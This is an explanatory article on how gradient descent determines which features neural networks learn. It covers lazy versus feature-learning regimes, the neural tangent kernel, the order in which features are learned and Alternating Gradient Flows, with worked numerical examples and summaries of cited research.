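# How gradient descent shapes the features neural networks learn, and what this means for generalisation

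## What is a learned feature, and why does the choice of features matter?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers train it by feeding it examples with known answers and letting an algorithm change the weights bit by bit until the outputs come close to those answers. A feature is a property of the input that the network computes internally and uses to predict. The network acquires its features during training, without anyone specifying them. For example, a network trained on photographs typically ends up with detectors for edges, then textures, then parts of objects and whole objects.

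Training examples rarely determine which features a network should have. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, a grass detector labels those photographs as well as a cow detector does. The difference appears only in other photographs, such as one of a cow on a beach. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti et al., 2025), one of several recent attempts at a general theory, describes what features networks learn, and how, as an open question.

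### A two-layer network and one step of training

Much of that theory concerns a network with two layers, which computes

f(x) = Σ a_i σ(w_i·x).

The input x is a list of numbers. Each hidden neuron i has its own list of input weights, w_i, and w_i·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The neuron then applies a nonlinear activation function σ to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output weight a_i sets how much neuron i contributes to the sum over neurons.

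Training starts from random weights, called the initialisation. A number called the seed fixes the random draw, so two runs with different seeds start from different weights. Suppose the network has two neurons and the draw gives w_1 = (0.2, 0.1), a_1 = 0.5, w_2 = (−0.3, 0.1) and a_2 = 0.4. The only training example is x = (1, 2), with the correct answer y = 1. Neuron 1 computes 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. Neuron 2 computes −0.1, which ReLU turns into 0. The output is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is 0.8 too low. The loss measures the error as a single number. With the usual squared loss, ½(y − f(x))², it is 0.32.

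Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight grows. Each step subtracts from every weight its entry in the gradient times a constant η, the learning rate. With η = 0.1, a_1 grows by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.032, and w_1 grows by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × (1, 2) = (0.04, 0.08). The output rises from 0.20 to 0.32, and the loss drops from 0.32 to 0.23. Real training repeats this many thousands of times over many examples. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard version, computes each step from a small batch of examples.

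The step also rotated neuron 1's weights from 27 to 37 degrees above the first axis, closer to the example at 63 degrees. The neuron now responds to a slightly different property of the input, which is a small instance of feature learning. Neuron 2 did not move because ReLU set its output to zero on this example, making its gradient zero. With another random seed, neuron 2 might have been the active one.

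### Why a perfect fit is not enough

Training error is the share of training examples that a network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples that the engineers held back from training. Test error estimates the probability that the network will misclassify a new example from the same source. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls this probability the true risk, and calls the difference between it and training error the generalisation gap.

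A network can have no training error and still give wrong answers on new inputs. Take a single neuron with a = 1 and two training examples, the input (1, 1) with answer 1 and the input (2, 2) with answer 2. The weights w = (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all fit both examples exactly, so the training data don't favour any of them. On the new input (1, 0), however, the three networks output 1, 0 and 0.5.

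Gradient descent still reaches a specific solution, which depends on the initialisation. Both training inputs are multiples of (1, 1), so every step adds the same amount to both entries of w and leaves the difference between them unchanged. If only w is trainable, fitting the data requires the entries to sum to 1, so a start at (0.1, 0.1) leads to (0.5, 0.5), and a start at (0.8, −0.2) leads to (1, 0).

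Large networks have a great deal of this freedom. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a network with about 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. With the correct labels, the network fitted all the training images and classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the network in the same way. It again fitted every training image, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing gives. They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d entries each. The network therefore had the capacity to memorise the training set, yet what it learned from the correct labels carried over to new images. How much carried over depended on the architecture.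 A plain fully connected network of similar size also fitted the correct labels perfectly, but reached only 52.39% on the test images.

Something must therefore select among the weight settings that fit, and the usual candidate is gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that in linear models it leads to a solution with small weights. In the toy example, starting at or near zero leads to (0.5, 0.5), the shortest weight vector that fits. Researchers dispute whether this explains the success of real networks. According to a rival view, the volume hypothesis, most of the weight settings that fit the data generalise well anyway, so almost any method of finding one would work.

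Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, tested the hypothesis on matrix factorisation, a simplified model related to neural networks in which a product of weight matrices has to reconstruct an unknown matrix from a few measurements. They compared gradient descent with a procedure that draws random weights until a draw fits the measurements. They proved that random drawing generalises worse as the layers grow wider, until it does no better than ignoring the data. With linear layers and suitably normalised weights, it approaches perfect generalisation as the network grows deeper. Gradient descent generalised well throughout their experiments.

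Results on ReLU networks give the volume hypothesis more support. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) considered weights drawn uniformly from all those that fit n examples in a network of width W and depth D. If some smaller network, of width w and depth d, can produce the labels, the probability of error on a new input is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is because the large network can reproduce the small one in a vast number of ways, which take up far more room among the fitting weights than the bad solutions do. But the bound grows with W, so for a fixed number of examples it gives no guarantee for very wide networks, where Alexander and colleagues found that random drawing failed. This evidence suggests that the architecture and gradient descent both help select the solution, in proportions that vary with the network's shape.

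Even if the selection favours simple functions, Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that simplicity alone does not ensure that a function generalises. Classical theory proves that an algorithm generalises if it chooses from a small enough *class* of functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no such theorem for the simplicity of an individual function, so a preference for simple functions helps only if simple functions happen to fit the world. Madhow and Wang's bound has the same limitation, since it assumes that a small network can account for the labels. To predict how a network will treat new inputs, we need to know which properties of the input it uses and whether they are the right ones for the task.

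### Competing definitions of a feature

"A property that the network computes and uses" is not yet something one can measure, and theorists have made it precise in several ways.

For the two-layer network, the most direct definition of a feature is a direction in input space. Neuron i's feature is the direction of w_i, and learning a feature means turning w_i, as in the worked example. This definition suits problems where the answer depends on only a few directions of a high-dimensional input. The network has learned the features once its input weights line up with those directions. The definition fits deeper layers less well, because their neurons receive the outputs of other neurons rather than the raw input.

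Another tradition defines features in terms of individual neurons. *Lecture notes* (2026), a course that leads from Gaussian processes to feature learning, describes neurons that become selective for input patterns relevant to the task. But single neurons are an awkward unit because, as *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (Jiang, Baek and Kolter, 2023) argues, several neurons may carry the same information, and one feature may be spread over many.

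Researchers who study how trained networks work therefore tend to speak of directions in a layer's activations, the list of its neurons' outputs. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input that a layer encodes as such a direction, with a coefficient for how strongly the pattern is present. Because the directions don't have to be at right angles to one another, a layer can encode more features than it has neurons.

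Jiang and colleagues define features using the principal components of the last layer's activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most from image to image. Anyone can compute these and compare them between networks. They extracted 50 from each of 20 networks trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10, and counted two components as the same feature if their values were correlated strongly enough across the images. The 1,000 components reduced to 680 features, so many of them appeared in only one network. The exact count depends on the correlation threshold.

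The most abstract definition comes from kernels, functions that score how similar two inputs are. In the neural tangent kernel, an input's features are the entries of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. In the worked example, before the step, the entries for the input (1, 2) are 0.4 for a_1, 0.5 and 1.0 for the two parts of w_1, and zero for everything in neuron 2. For the input (2, 1), the entries for a_1 and w_1 are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, and those for neuron 2 are again zero. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a similarity of 1.2.

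Multiplying that similarity (1.2) by the learning rate (0.1) and the error (0.8) predicts that training on one input will shift the output on the other by 0.096. The actual shift was 0.101, slightly larger because the gradient changed during the step. Theories of fixed-feature training, in which the internal features barely move, leave out this change.

A second kernel compares inputs by their last-layer activations. Its features are its eigenfunctions, which are patterns across inputs, ranked by strength, that together reconstruct the kernel. On a finite set of images, this is the same decomposition that yields Jiang and colleagues' principal components, but it gives patterns across images instead of directions across neurons.

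Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a learned feature. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) finds no consensus even for simple fully connected networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, lists a formal definition among its ten open problems. According to the review, everyone agrees that feature learning at least requires the hidden activations on a given input to change from their values at initialisation.

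How much a network's features change during training is a poor guide to how useful they are. Göring, London and colleagues (2025) separate the strength of feature learning from the quality of the features in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*. Strength is how far the internal representation moves, and quality is measured by how much the trained network outperforms its own tangent kernel at initialisation. They trained networks on correct labels and on shuffled labels, which leave nothing useful to learn. For an image network on CIFAR-10, the tangent kernel moved about as far in both cases. On an artificial task, it moved further with correct labels once there were enough examples, but rescaling the network's output removed that difference and left the test error largely unchanged. The tests covered only small networks and two tasks, but they are enough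 to show that the amount of change alone cannot establish that a network generalises well.

### Ensembles, distillation and two kinds of label

Much of the evidence about features comes from comparing single networks with ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) reports that averaging ten networks that differ only in their random seeds can add about five percentage points of test accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. Each of the ten already fits the training data, so the gain must come from differences in how they classify new images. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the gain to multi-view data, in which most examples carry several features and any one of them would be enough to classify the example.

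Ordinary training uses hard labels, which name one correct class, such as "cat". A soft label gives a probability to every class, for instance 90% cat and 10% car for a picture of a cat with something car-like about it. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes a form of distillation that trains one network, the student, to match the soft labels of a larger network or an ensemble, the teacher. The student can recover much of the ensemble's advantage even when it sees only the original training images.

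A theory of learned features must therefore answer three questions. Which features does gradient descent find, in what order and from how much data? How do the features of a single network differ from those of an ensemble or a distilled student? And how much of a network's accuracy on new data, including data unlike its training data, do its features explain?

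## When does training change a network's features, and when does that help?

In the earlier worked example, the tangent kernel slightly underestimated the effect of one training step because the step changed the gradient. Over thousands of steps, such discrepancies can grow until the initial kernel no longer predicts what the trained network does. If they stay negligible, the network only learns how to combine the features it started with. Researchers call this fixed-feature, lazy or kernel training, and they call training that changes the features feature learning or rich training. The same network can do either, depending on how engineers scale its output and initial weights.

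### The linearised network

Write θ for the list of all the weights and θ₀ for their initial values. As long as the weights stay close to θ₀, a first-order approximation describes the network:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and the right-hand side is the linearised network. It can be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in the weights. The random initialisation fixes ∇f(x; θ₀), and training chooses only the coefficients θ − θ₀. With the squared loss, training the linearised network is ordinary linear regression, as Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) explain in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. The inputs are the gradients, and the targets are the differences y − f(x; θ₀) between the correct answers and the initial outputs.

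One step of gradient descent on training examples x_i with answers y_i changes the linearised network's output on any input x by

η Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) K(x, x_i), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and the formula sums the earlier calculation over all the training examples. Because K never changes, it determines the outcome of training. The trained network's output on x is its initial output plus a weighted sum of the similarities K(x, x_i), with the weights chosen so that the total fits the training answers.

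Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved two theorems about very wide networks under a common scaling of the weights, which *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning* (2024) restates. As the hidden layers grow towards infinite width, the kernel at initialisation converges to a limit that does not depend on the random initial weights, and it stays at that limit during training. Two such networks with different seeds therefore have the same features and differ only in their initial outputs, which limits how much combining them in an ensemble can help.

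Theorists value this limit because they can solve it. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists can trace how the architecture shapes the kernel and predict the average test error for a given target and input distribution. But the linearised network often needs far more examples than a real one, and it doesn't explain how features form.

### How the output scale decides the regime

A network with two weights is enough to show both regimes. Let

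f(x) = α(uv − 1)x,

where u and v start at 1 and the constant α scales the output. The output starts at 0, and training has to raise it to 1 at x = 1. The two weights stay equal by symmetry, so training ends when α(u² − 1) = 1, or u = √(1 + 1/α). The gradient with respect to (u, v) is (αvx, αux), which makes the kernel α²(u² + v²)xx′.

| | α = 1 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Final value of u and v | 1.414 | 1.005 |
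| Change in each weight | 41% | 0.5% |
| Kernel at x = x′ = 1, before and after | 2 and 4 | 20,000 and 20,200 |
| Change in the kernel | 100% | 1% |

The linearised network is α(u + v − 2)x, and it reaches the target when each weight has grown by 1/(2α). With α = 100, the real network's output at those weights is 1.0025, so the approximation is nearly perfect. With α = 1, the output is 1.25.

With a single input, the kernel can only grow or shrink, but with two it can also change shape. Suppose f(x) = α[(u_1v_1 − 1)x_1 + (u_2v_2 − 1)x_2], all four weights start at 1, and we train on the example (1, 0) with target 1. The weights u_2 and v_2 have zero gradient and do not change, while u_1 and v_1 grow as before. With α = 1, the kernel changes from 2x_1x_1′ + 2x_2x_2′ to 4x_1x_1′ + 2x_2x_2′. The first input now has twice the weight of the second in the kernel, so further training will correct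 errors along the first input twice as fast. With α = 100, the two coefficients end at 20,200 and 20,000, so the inputs still have almost equal weight.

Chizat and colleagues derived a general criterion for the squared loss. A network stays close to its linearisation if

κ = (distance from the initial outputs to the correct ones) × (curvature) / (slope)²

is much smaller than 1. Slope and curvature measure the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Multiplying the output by α multiplies both derivatives by α, so κ falls as 1/α. In the two-weight network κ = 1/(2α), which is 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.005 for α = 100. For networks whose output starts at zero, Chizat and colleagues proved that over a fixed training time, with the loss divided by α², the weights move by an amount of order 1/α. The outputs of the real and linearised networks also differ by an amount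 of order 1/α. The proof uses nothing specific to neural networks, so almost any model with adjustable weights can train in this way.

Large initial weights have a similar effect. In a ReLU network with q layers and no constant terms, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^q. A network with large initial weights trains with nearly fixed features as long as its initial output stays moderate, for example because pairs of neurons cancel each other.

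Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment from Chizat and colleagues, training a network with 200 hidden neurons to imitate one with three on two-dimensional inputs. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the 200 weight vectors grew and gathered around the directions of the smaller network's three weight vectors. With a multiplier of 30, they barely moved, though the loss still fell.

### What width does

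In the theorems on infinite width, the features stay fixed during training. Chizat and colleagues traced this to the scaling factor that usually comes with width, rather than to width itself. Consider a two-layer network that adds up the contributions of m neurons and multiplies the sum by a factor. At the start the contributions have random signs and largely cancel, so a factor of 1/√m keeps the initial output at an ordinary size. Suppose m is 10,000 and training has to raise the output by 1. The factor is 1/100, so the contributions must rise by 100 in total, or by 0.01 per neuron on average. In a wider network, each neuron changes even less.

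With a factor of 1/m, the contributions must rise by 10,000 in total, or 1 per neuron, and the rise per neuron is the same at any width. The output is an average over neurons, so theorists can describe even an infinitely wide network by a probability distribution ν over its neurons' weights. In *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026) write such a mean-field network as f(x) = ∫ aσ(w·x) dν(a, w). Training changes ν, so the features change.

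The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, extends this idea to deep networks. It scales the initial weights, the output multiplier and the learning rates with width so that the features keep evolving in very wide networks. According to Simon and colleagues, every scaling that neither blows up nor becomes trivial either freezes the features or lets them evolve. They also note that in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the best learning rate falls with width under the standard scaling but hardly changes under μP. Engineers can therefore tune a small model and reuse its settings in a large one.

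### Where learned features lower the test error

Chizat and colleagues tested whether fixed-feature training could account for the accuracy of image networks. They trained widened versions of two convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet, on CIFAR-10. With normal training, test accuracy was 89.7% for VGG-11 and 91.0% for ResNet. When the researchers multiplied the networks' output by ten million to enforce the linearised regime, accuracy fell to 61.7% and 56.7%. Simpler methods had reached 84.2% with random features and 82.3% with hand-designed ones.

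The loss of learned features probably explains only part of this drop. The linearised networks fitted only 61.0% and 55.0% of the training images, because gradient descent makes very slow progress on such badly conditioned regressions. Chizat and colleagues mention that another group's linearised convolutional network, designed to avoid this problem, reached 77.4% test accuracy. That is still about 12 points below their own normally trained VGG-11, although the two set-ups differed in other ways.

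In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) study a case that can be calculated in full, which makes it easier to see why learned features help. The case is a deep linear network, which has several layers but no activation function. It can represent only linear functions of its input, so its features can differ only in how much weight they give to each input direction. But its weights multiply one another across layers, like u and v above, so training can change those features.

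The inputs have D entries, with variance 1 + γ along one direction and variance 1 along all the others. The correct answer is a linear function of the input plus noise with variance σ². The alignment between the high-variance direction and the direction that determines the answer is ρ, which lies between −1 and 1. There are n = ψD training examples.

Bhandarkar and Hanin trained the network for a single step and calculated how similar the activations of layer ℓ are for two inputs. Before the step, in a very wide network, the similarity is x·x′/D. After it, the similarity is

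x·x′/D + (η²d_ℓ/n²) s(x)s(x′), with s(x) = Σ_i y_i (x_i·x)/D.

The step has added one feature, s(x), a crude guess at the answer for x that weights each training answer by its input's similarity to x. The coefficient d_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ+1)(2ℓ+1)/6 is 1 in the first layer and 385 in the tenth, so the new feature is much stronger in deep layers.

Bhandarkar and Hanin measured the benefit by fitting the training answers with kernel ridge regression, once using the similarities from before the step and once using those from after it. This method predicts from the similarities and penalises complicated solutions. The new similarities give exactly the old predictions multiplied by a constant of at least 1. The penalty shrinks predictions towards zero, and the constant partly reverses this, which makes the average prediction more accurate but also amplifies the noise in the training answers. Without a penalty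 the constant is 1, so the new feature makes no difference.

The trade is worth making if the answer depends strongly enough on the high-variance direction. Bhandarkar and Hanin proved that the new similarities beat the old ones, even with the best penalty for the old ones, whenever

(1+γψ)² / [γ(1+γ)(1−ψ)²] < ρ²/σ² < (1+γψ)³ / [γ(1+γ)(1−ψ)³].

With half as many examples as input entries (ψ = 0.5) and γ = 10, the range for ρ²/σ² is 1.3 to 15.7. A moderate alignment of ρ = 0.6 with noise σ = 0.5 gives 1.44, which is just inside. With γ = 1, the range starts at 4.5, and at the same noise level even perfect alignment gives only 4, which is below it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so there may be an advantage outside the range. There is no advantage if all directions have equal variance (γ = 0) or if the high-variance direction is irrelevant to the answer (ρ = 0). They proved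 that in both cases the old similarities with λ = σ² give the lowest error. Their simulations with 1,000 input entries and 500 examples agreed with the formulas.

The result covers one step in a linear network. Bhandarkar and Hanin contrast it with nonlinear two-layer networks, where Ba and colleagues found in 2022 that one step can improve generalisation even when the inputs vary equally in all directions. The improvement therefore doesn't always require a special direction in the inputs.

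### Where learned features raise the test error

A network that concentrates on a few directions can also miss useful information. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) studied fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer and the design doesn't take into account which pixels are neighbours. On three standard image datasets, very wide networks of this kind had higher test error when they learned features than when they used the NTK's fixed features.

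Petrini and colleagues explained this with a simple task in which the inputs lie on a sphere and the correct output is the same for all of them. A very wide fixed-feature network sums neurons pointing in all directions, and the result is smooth. Feature learning leaves at most about as many distinct neurons as there are training examples. Each ReLU neuron has a kink where its output turns from zero to positive, and a sum of only a few such functions approximates a constant poorly between the training points.

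They derived how fast the squared test error falls with the number of examples n. If the target is smooth and the inputs have d entries, the error falls as n^−(2 + 2/(d−1)) with the fixed features of the NTK and as n^−(1 + 3/(d−1)) with learned features. The rates are equal for d = 2. For d = 5 they are n^−2.5 and n^−1.75, so ten times as much data cuts the error about 316-fold with fixed features and 56-fold with learned ones. If the target is rough enough, its roughness limits both methods equally and fixed features lose their advantage. The derivation is not fully rigorous in higher dimensions, but experiments with d = 2, 3 and 5 broadly confirmed the rates.

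Images resemble the smooth case in that slightly stretching or bending a picture of a cat leaves it a picture of a cat. Petrini and colleagues deformed test images so that each pixel moved by one position on average, then measured how much the network's output changed relative to the change caused by random noise of the same size. On all three collections, fixed-feature networks were less sensitive to the deformations than networks that learned their features. This fits their explanation, although it doesn't prove that the sensitivity caused the extra errors.

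This reasoning doesn't apply to convolutional networks. The best image networks become *less* sensitive to deformations as they learn features, and Petrini and colleagues left open the question of why. So whether learned features help on images depends on the architecture as well as the data.

Both comparisons are between extremes. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) explored the range between them in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*. They multiplied a network's output by a constant c and divided the learning rate by c, so a smaller c means stronger feature learning. They trained VGG19 and three sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-100 with many combinations of c and learning rate, using three seeds for each, and compared only settings that fitted more than 99% of the training images.

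Every network did best at an intermediate strength of feature learning. In one network, the best test accuracy rose from 53.57% at the usual scale, c = 1, to 59.76% at c = 1/16, where feature learning is stronger, and fell again at still smaller values of c. On artificial dog pictures, choosing the right strength mattered more as the researchers made the pictures more complex.

Yeom and colleagues traced the decline at high strengths to what they call over-alignment. Their theory concerns a two-layer ReLU network trained to separate two classes, one with examples scattered around a point s and the other around −s. The best possible classifier uses the direction of s, but the network is trained on a limited number of noisy examples, whose average points in a somewhat different direction. If the initial weights are very small, training has two phases. The neurons first rotate towards the average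 of the training examples while the loss hardly changes. Then they grow and the loss falls, but they mostly keep their directions. The smaller the initial weights, the more closely the neurons align with the average, including the part due to chance.

Suppose that s has length 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, and the training average is 30 degrees away from s. The best classifier gets 2.3% of new examples wrong, while one that points exactly along the training average gets 4.2% wrong. With larger initial weights, the final direction depends less on the average, so it can lie closer to s, but it can also over-fit the noise in individual examples. The best initial scale balances this over-fitting against the error from following the average too closely.

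With more data, there should be less reason to limit feature learning, because the training average gets closer to s. Yeom and colleagues found this pattern in small convolutional networks, where the best c fell as the training set grew, roughly as their theory predicts. But their proof assumes that any two training examples of the same class point in broadly similar directions, and that examples of different classes point in broadly opposite ones. It also doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent or data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). The evidence for an intermediate optimum in VGG and ResNet is therefore stronger than the evidence for this explanation of it.

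### Is fine-tuning a case of fixed-feature training?

Developers pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning takes place close to the linearised regime. The criterion κ may explain why, since it is proportional to the distance between the initial outputs and the correct ones, and a pretrained model often starts fairly close to the outputs its developers want.

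In the two-weight network with α = 1, the first round of training moved each weight by 41% and doubled the kernel. If a second round has to raise the output from 1 to 1.1, the weights grow from 1.414 to 1.449, or by 2.5%, and the kernel grows by 5%. So after a network has learned features in one round of training, they may stay almost fixed in the next.

If fine-tuning does work like this, the fixed features are ∇f(x; θ₀), where θ₀ is the pretrained weights. These features already contain what the model learned from its pretraining text, so the poor results of linearised image networks, whose features came from random weights, would not show how well fine-tuning generalises. Before fine-tuning, developers could use the kernel to estimate which other outputs training on a given example would affect. Fine-tuning would mainly change how strongly the model uses its existing features, and could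 not teach a skill for which they are inadequate. A long fine-tuning run, or one that requires very different outputs, could still move the weights far enough to change the features.

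## In what order are features learned?

When training changes a network's features, the network rarely learns them all at the same pace. Some properties of the data affect the output within a few steps and others only much later, so the features the network uses depend partly on when training stops. Theorists understand this order best in linear networks, where they can solve the equations of training exactly.

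### An exact solution for a two-layer linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied the network y = W₂W₁x, which has one hidden layer and no activation function. Suppose its two training examples pair the input (1, 0) with the correct answer (2.5, 1.5) and the input (0, 1) with the correct answer (1.5, 2.5). The singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and answers into modes, each of which links one input pattern to one answer pattern with a strength s.

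There are two modes here. The mode with s = 4 contains what the examples have in common, and a network that had learned only this mode would output (2, 2) for both inputs. The mode with s = 1 contains the difference between the examples, and adds (0.5, −0.5) to the first output and (−0.5, 0.5) to the second.

From suitable initial weights, each mode trains independently of the others, like a network with just two weights. One weight, a, carries the input pattern into the hidden layer, and the other, b, carries it on to the output. Their product u = ab is the strength the network currently gives to the mode, and training has to bring it to s. With very small steps, gradient descent becomes

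τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. If a and b start equal, they stay equal. The rate of change of u is then b da/dt + a db/dt, which gives

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

While u is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, and it levels off as it approaches s. Starting from u₀, the solution is the S-shaped curve

u(t) = s / [1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)],

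which reaches half its final height at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1). With u₀ = 0.001, the two modes arrive at very different times.

| | s = 4 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 10% of full strength | 0.76τ | 2.35τ |
| Reaches 50% | 1.04τ | 3.45τ |
| Reaches 90% | 1.31τ | 4.55τ |
| Strength at t = 2τ | 3.998 | 0.052 |

At t = 2τ, the network outputs about (2.03, 1.97) for the first input and (1.97, 2.03) for the second, so it barely distinguishes them. With a single layer of weights, each mode would instead obey τ du/dt = s − u, and both would reach half strength at the same time, at 0.69τ if they started from zero. The order arises because weights are multiplied across layers, so each weight's growth depends on the size of the other.

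Suppose the true answer to both inputs is (2, 2), and the difference between the training answers is measurement error. Stopping at 2τ gives nearly correct answers, while training to the end reproduces the error. Simon and colleagues mention this separation of signal from noise as a hypothesis for why the order of learning helps networks generalise. The separation depends on the noise being weaker than the signal. If the difference between the training answers is real, stopping at 2τ prevents the network from learning it fully.

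This order also depends on small initial weights. With u₀ = 0.1, the weak mode already has a third of its strength by the time the strong one reaches 90%, so no stopping point separates them cleanly. According to Simon and colleagues, greater depth, noisier mini-batches and an explicit penalty on large weights also make the order more distinct.

The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and initial weights that already line up with the modes. Saxe and colleagues checked it against simulations that started from small random weights. The formula matched the simulated curves reasonably well on data from a branching tree with 32 items, each with 1,000 properties. A network with a nonlinear activation function followed similar curves on the same data, although they warned that the similarity probably depends on the problem.

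### Alternating Gradient Flows

In this solution, learning one mode doesn't affect how the others are learned. In most networks, though, several neurons could fit the same part of the answer, so what one learns changes what is left for the others. Kunin and colleagues' theory, Alternating Gradient Flows (AGF), covers this case for two-layer networks, including some nonlinear ones, that start from very small weights. It approximates gradient descent by two alternating steps.

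At first every neuron is dormant, with weights so small that it hardly affects the output. Write r(x) for the residual, the correct answer minus the combined output of the active neurons. A dormant neuron i has the utility

U_i = E[f_i(x) r(x)], where f_i(x) = a_i σ(w_i·x)

and E is the average over the data. The utility is high if the neuron's output rises and falls with what the network still gets wrong.

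In the first step, the weights of each dormant neuron turn towards higher utility. They also grow, at a rate that increases with the utility, but they start so small that the loss stays almost flat. The dormant neurons don't influence one another, because none of them noticeably changes the residual. The step ends when the weights of one neuron reach a length of about 1 and that neuron becomes active.

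In the second step, the active neurons train together, and the loss drops sharply until they can lower it no further. An active neuron can shrink and become dormant again if the others make it redundant. The remaining error defines a new residual, which gives the dormant neurons new utilities. These neurons then repeat the first step, starting from the directions and lengths they have reached. The cycle continues until no dormant neurons remain or the loss reaches a local minimum.

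The resulting loss curve looks like a staircase. On each flat stretch the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero even though some directions still lead downhill. For the linear example above, AGF puts the activations at 0.78τ and 3.11τ, somewhat before the modes reach half strength at 1.04τ and 3.45τ. The relative gap shrinks as the initial weights get smaller.

Kunin and colleagues proved that AGF becomes exact for diagonal linear networks. Such a network multiplies each input entry by a coefficient, which is the product of two weights, and adds up the results. Pesme and Flammarion had already found an algorithm that gives the order and timing of the network's jumps under gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, as the initial weights approach zero. Kunin and colleagues showed that AGF produces the same sequence in that limit, provided that the inputs have no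 accidental linear dependencies.

Suppose such a network has two input entries, one for a small cow and one for the large patch of grass around it. The cow entry equals the correct answer and has variance 1. The grass entry has a correlation of only 0.8 with the answer, but twice the standard deviation. A dormant coefficient's growth depends on the average product of its input entry and the residual, which is initially 1 for the cow and 1.6 for the grass. If a coefficient activates when this quantity, added up over time, reaches 1, the grass coefficient activates first, at time 0.625.

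The grass coefficient settles at 0.4, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.18. Because the grass now accounts for much of the answer, the cow's average product drops from 1 to 0.36. This delays the cow's activation to time 1.67, rather than time 1 without the grass. The coefficients then move to 1 for the cow and 0 for the grass, which goes dormant again. If training stopped before time 1.67, the network would rely entirely on grass.

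No one has yet proved in general that AGF matches gradient descent for other networks. Kunin and colleagues reproduced known results for a simplified transformer and for fully connected linear networks, though the second result is partly a conjecture supported by simulations. Their theory covers only two-layer networks, and the loss curves of practical networks often have no visible steps. They point out that a smooth curve could still be the sum of many small steps. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that other researchers have proposed movement from saddle to saddle as the mechanism behind simplicity bias (the tendency to learn simple patterns first) in many architectures.

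### Modular addition and its Fourier features

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with p = 12 hours, 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers who study the inner workings of trained networks often use this task because its solution has a clear mathematical form. Kunin and colleagues used AGF to explain how that solution arises.

In their version, a list of p numbers, called the template, represents 0, and the template shifted a places around a circle represents a. The network receives the shifted templates for a and b and has to output the template shifted by a + b places. Any template is the sum of a constant, which they removed, and cosine waves that go round the circle a whole number of times. A wave's frequency is the number of times it goes round, and its Fourier coefficient measures how much of it the template contains.

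Waves suit the task because shifting a wave by a places only changes its phase, by an angle A proportional to a. Adding two numbers therefore means adding two angles. The neurons square their input, and the square of cos A + cos B contains the product

2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The network needs only the cos(A + B) term. Six neurons per frequency, with suitably spread phases, are enough to cancel the other terms.

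Kunin and colleagues proved that a dormant neuron's utility is highest when its weights form cosine waves at the frequency with the largest coefficient in the template. No other direction is a local maximum, so nearly every neuron turns towards that frequency. Once a group of neurons has fitted it, the utility keeps the same form but with that frequency removed. The next group aligns with the frequency that has the second-largest coefficient, and so on. They assume that all the neurons in a group activate together, which makes the problem tractable.

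In one experiment, p was 20 and the template contained frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. The 18 neurons learned the frequencies in that order. According to the theory, learning each frequency reduces the loss by its squared coefficient divided by p, which gives reductions of 5, 1.25 and 0.31. The minimum waiting time grows as the inverse cube of the coefficient, so halving the coefficient makes the minimum wait eight times as long.

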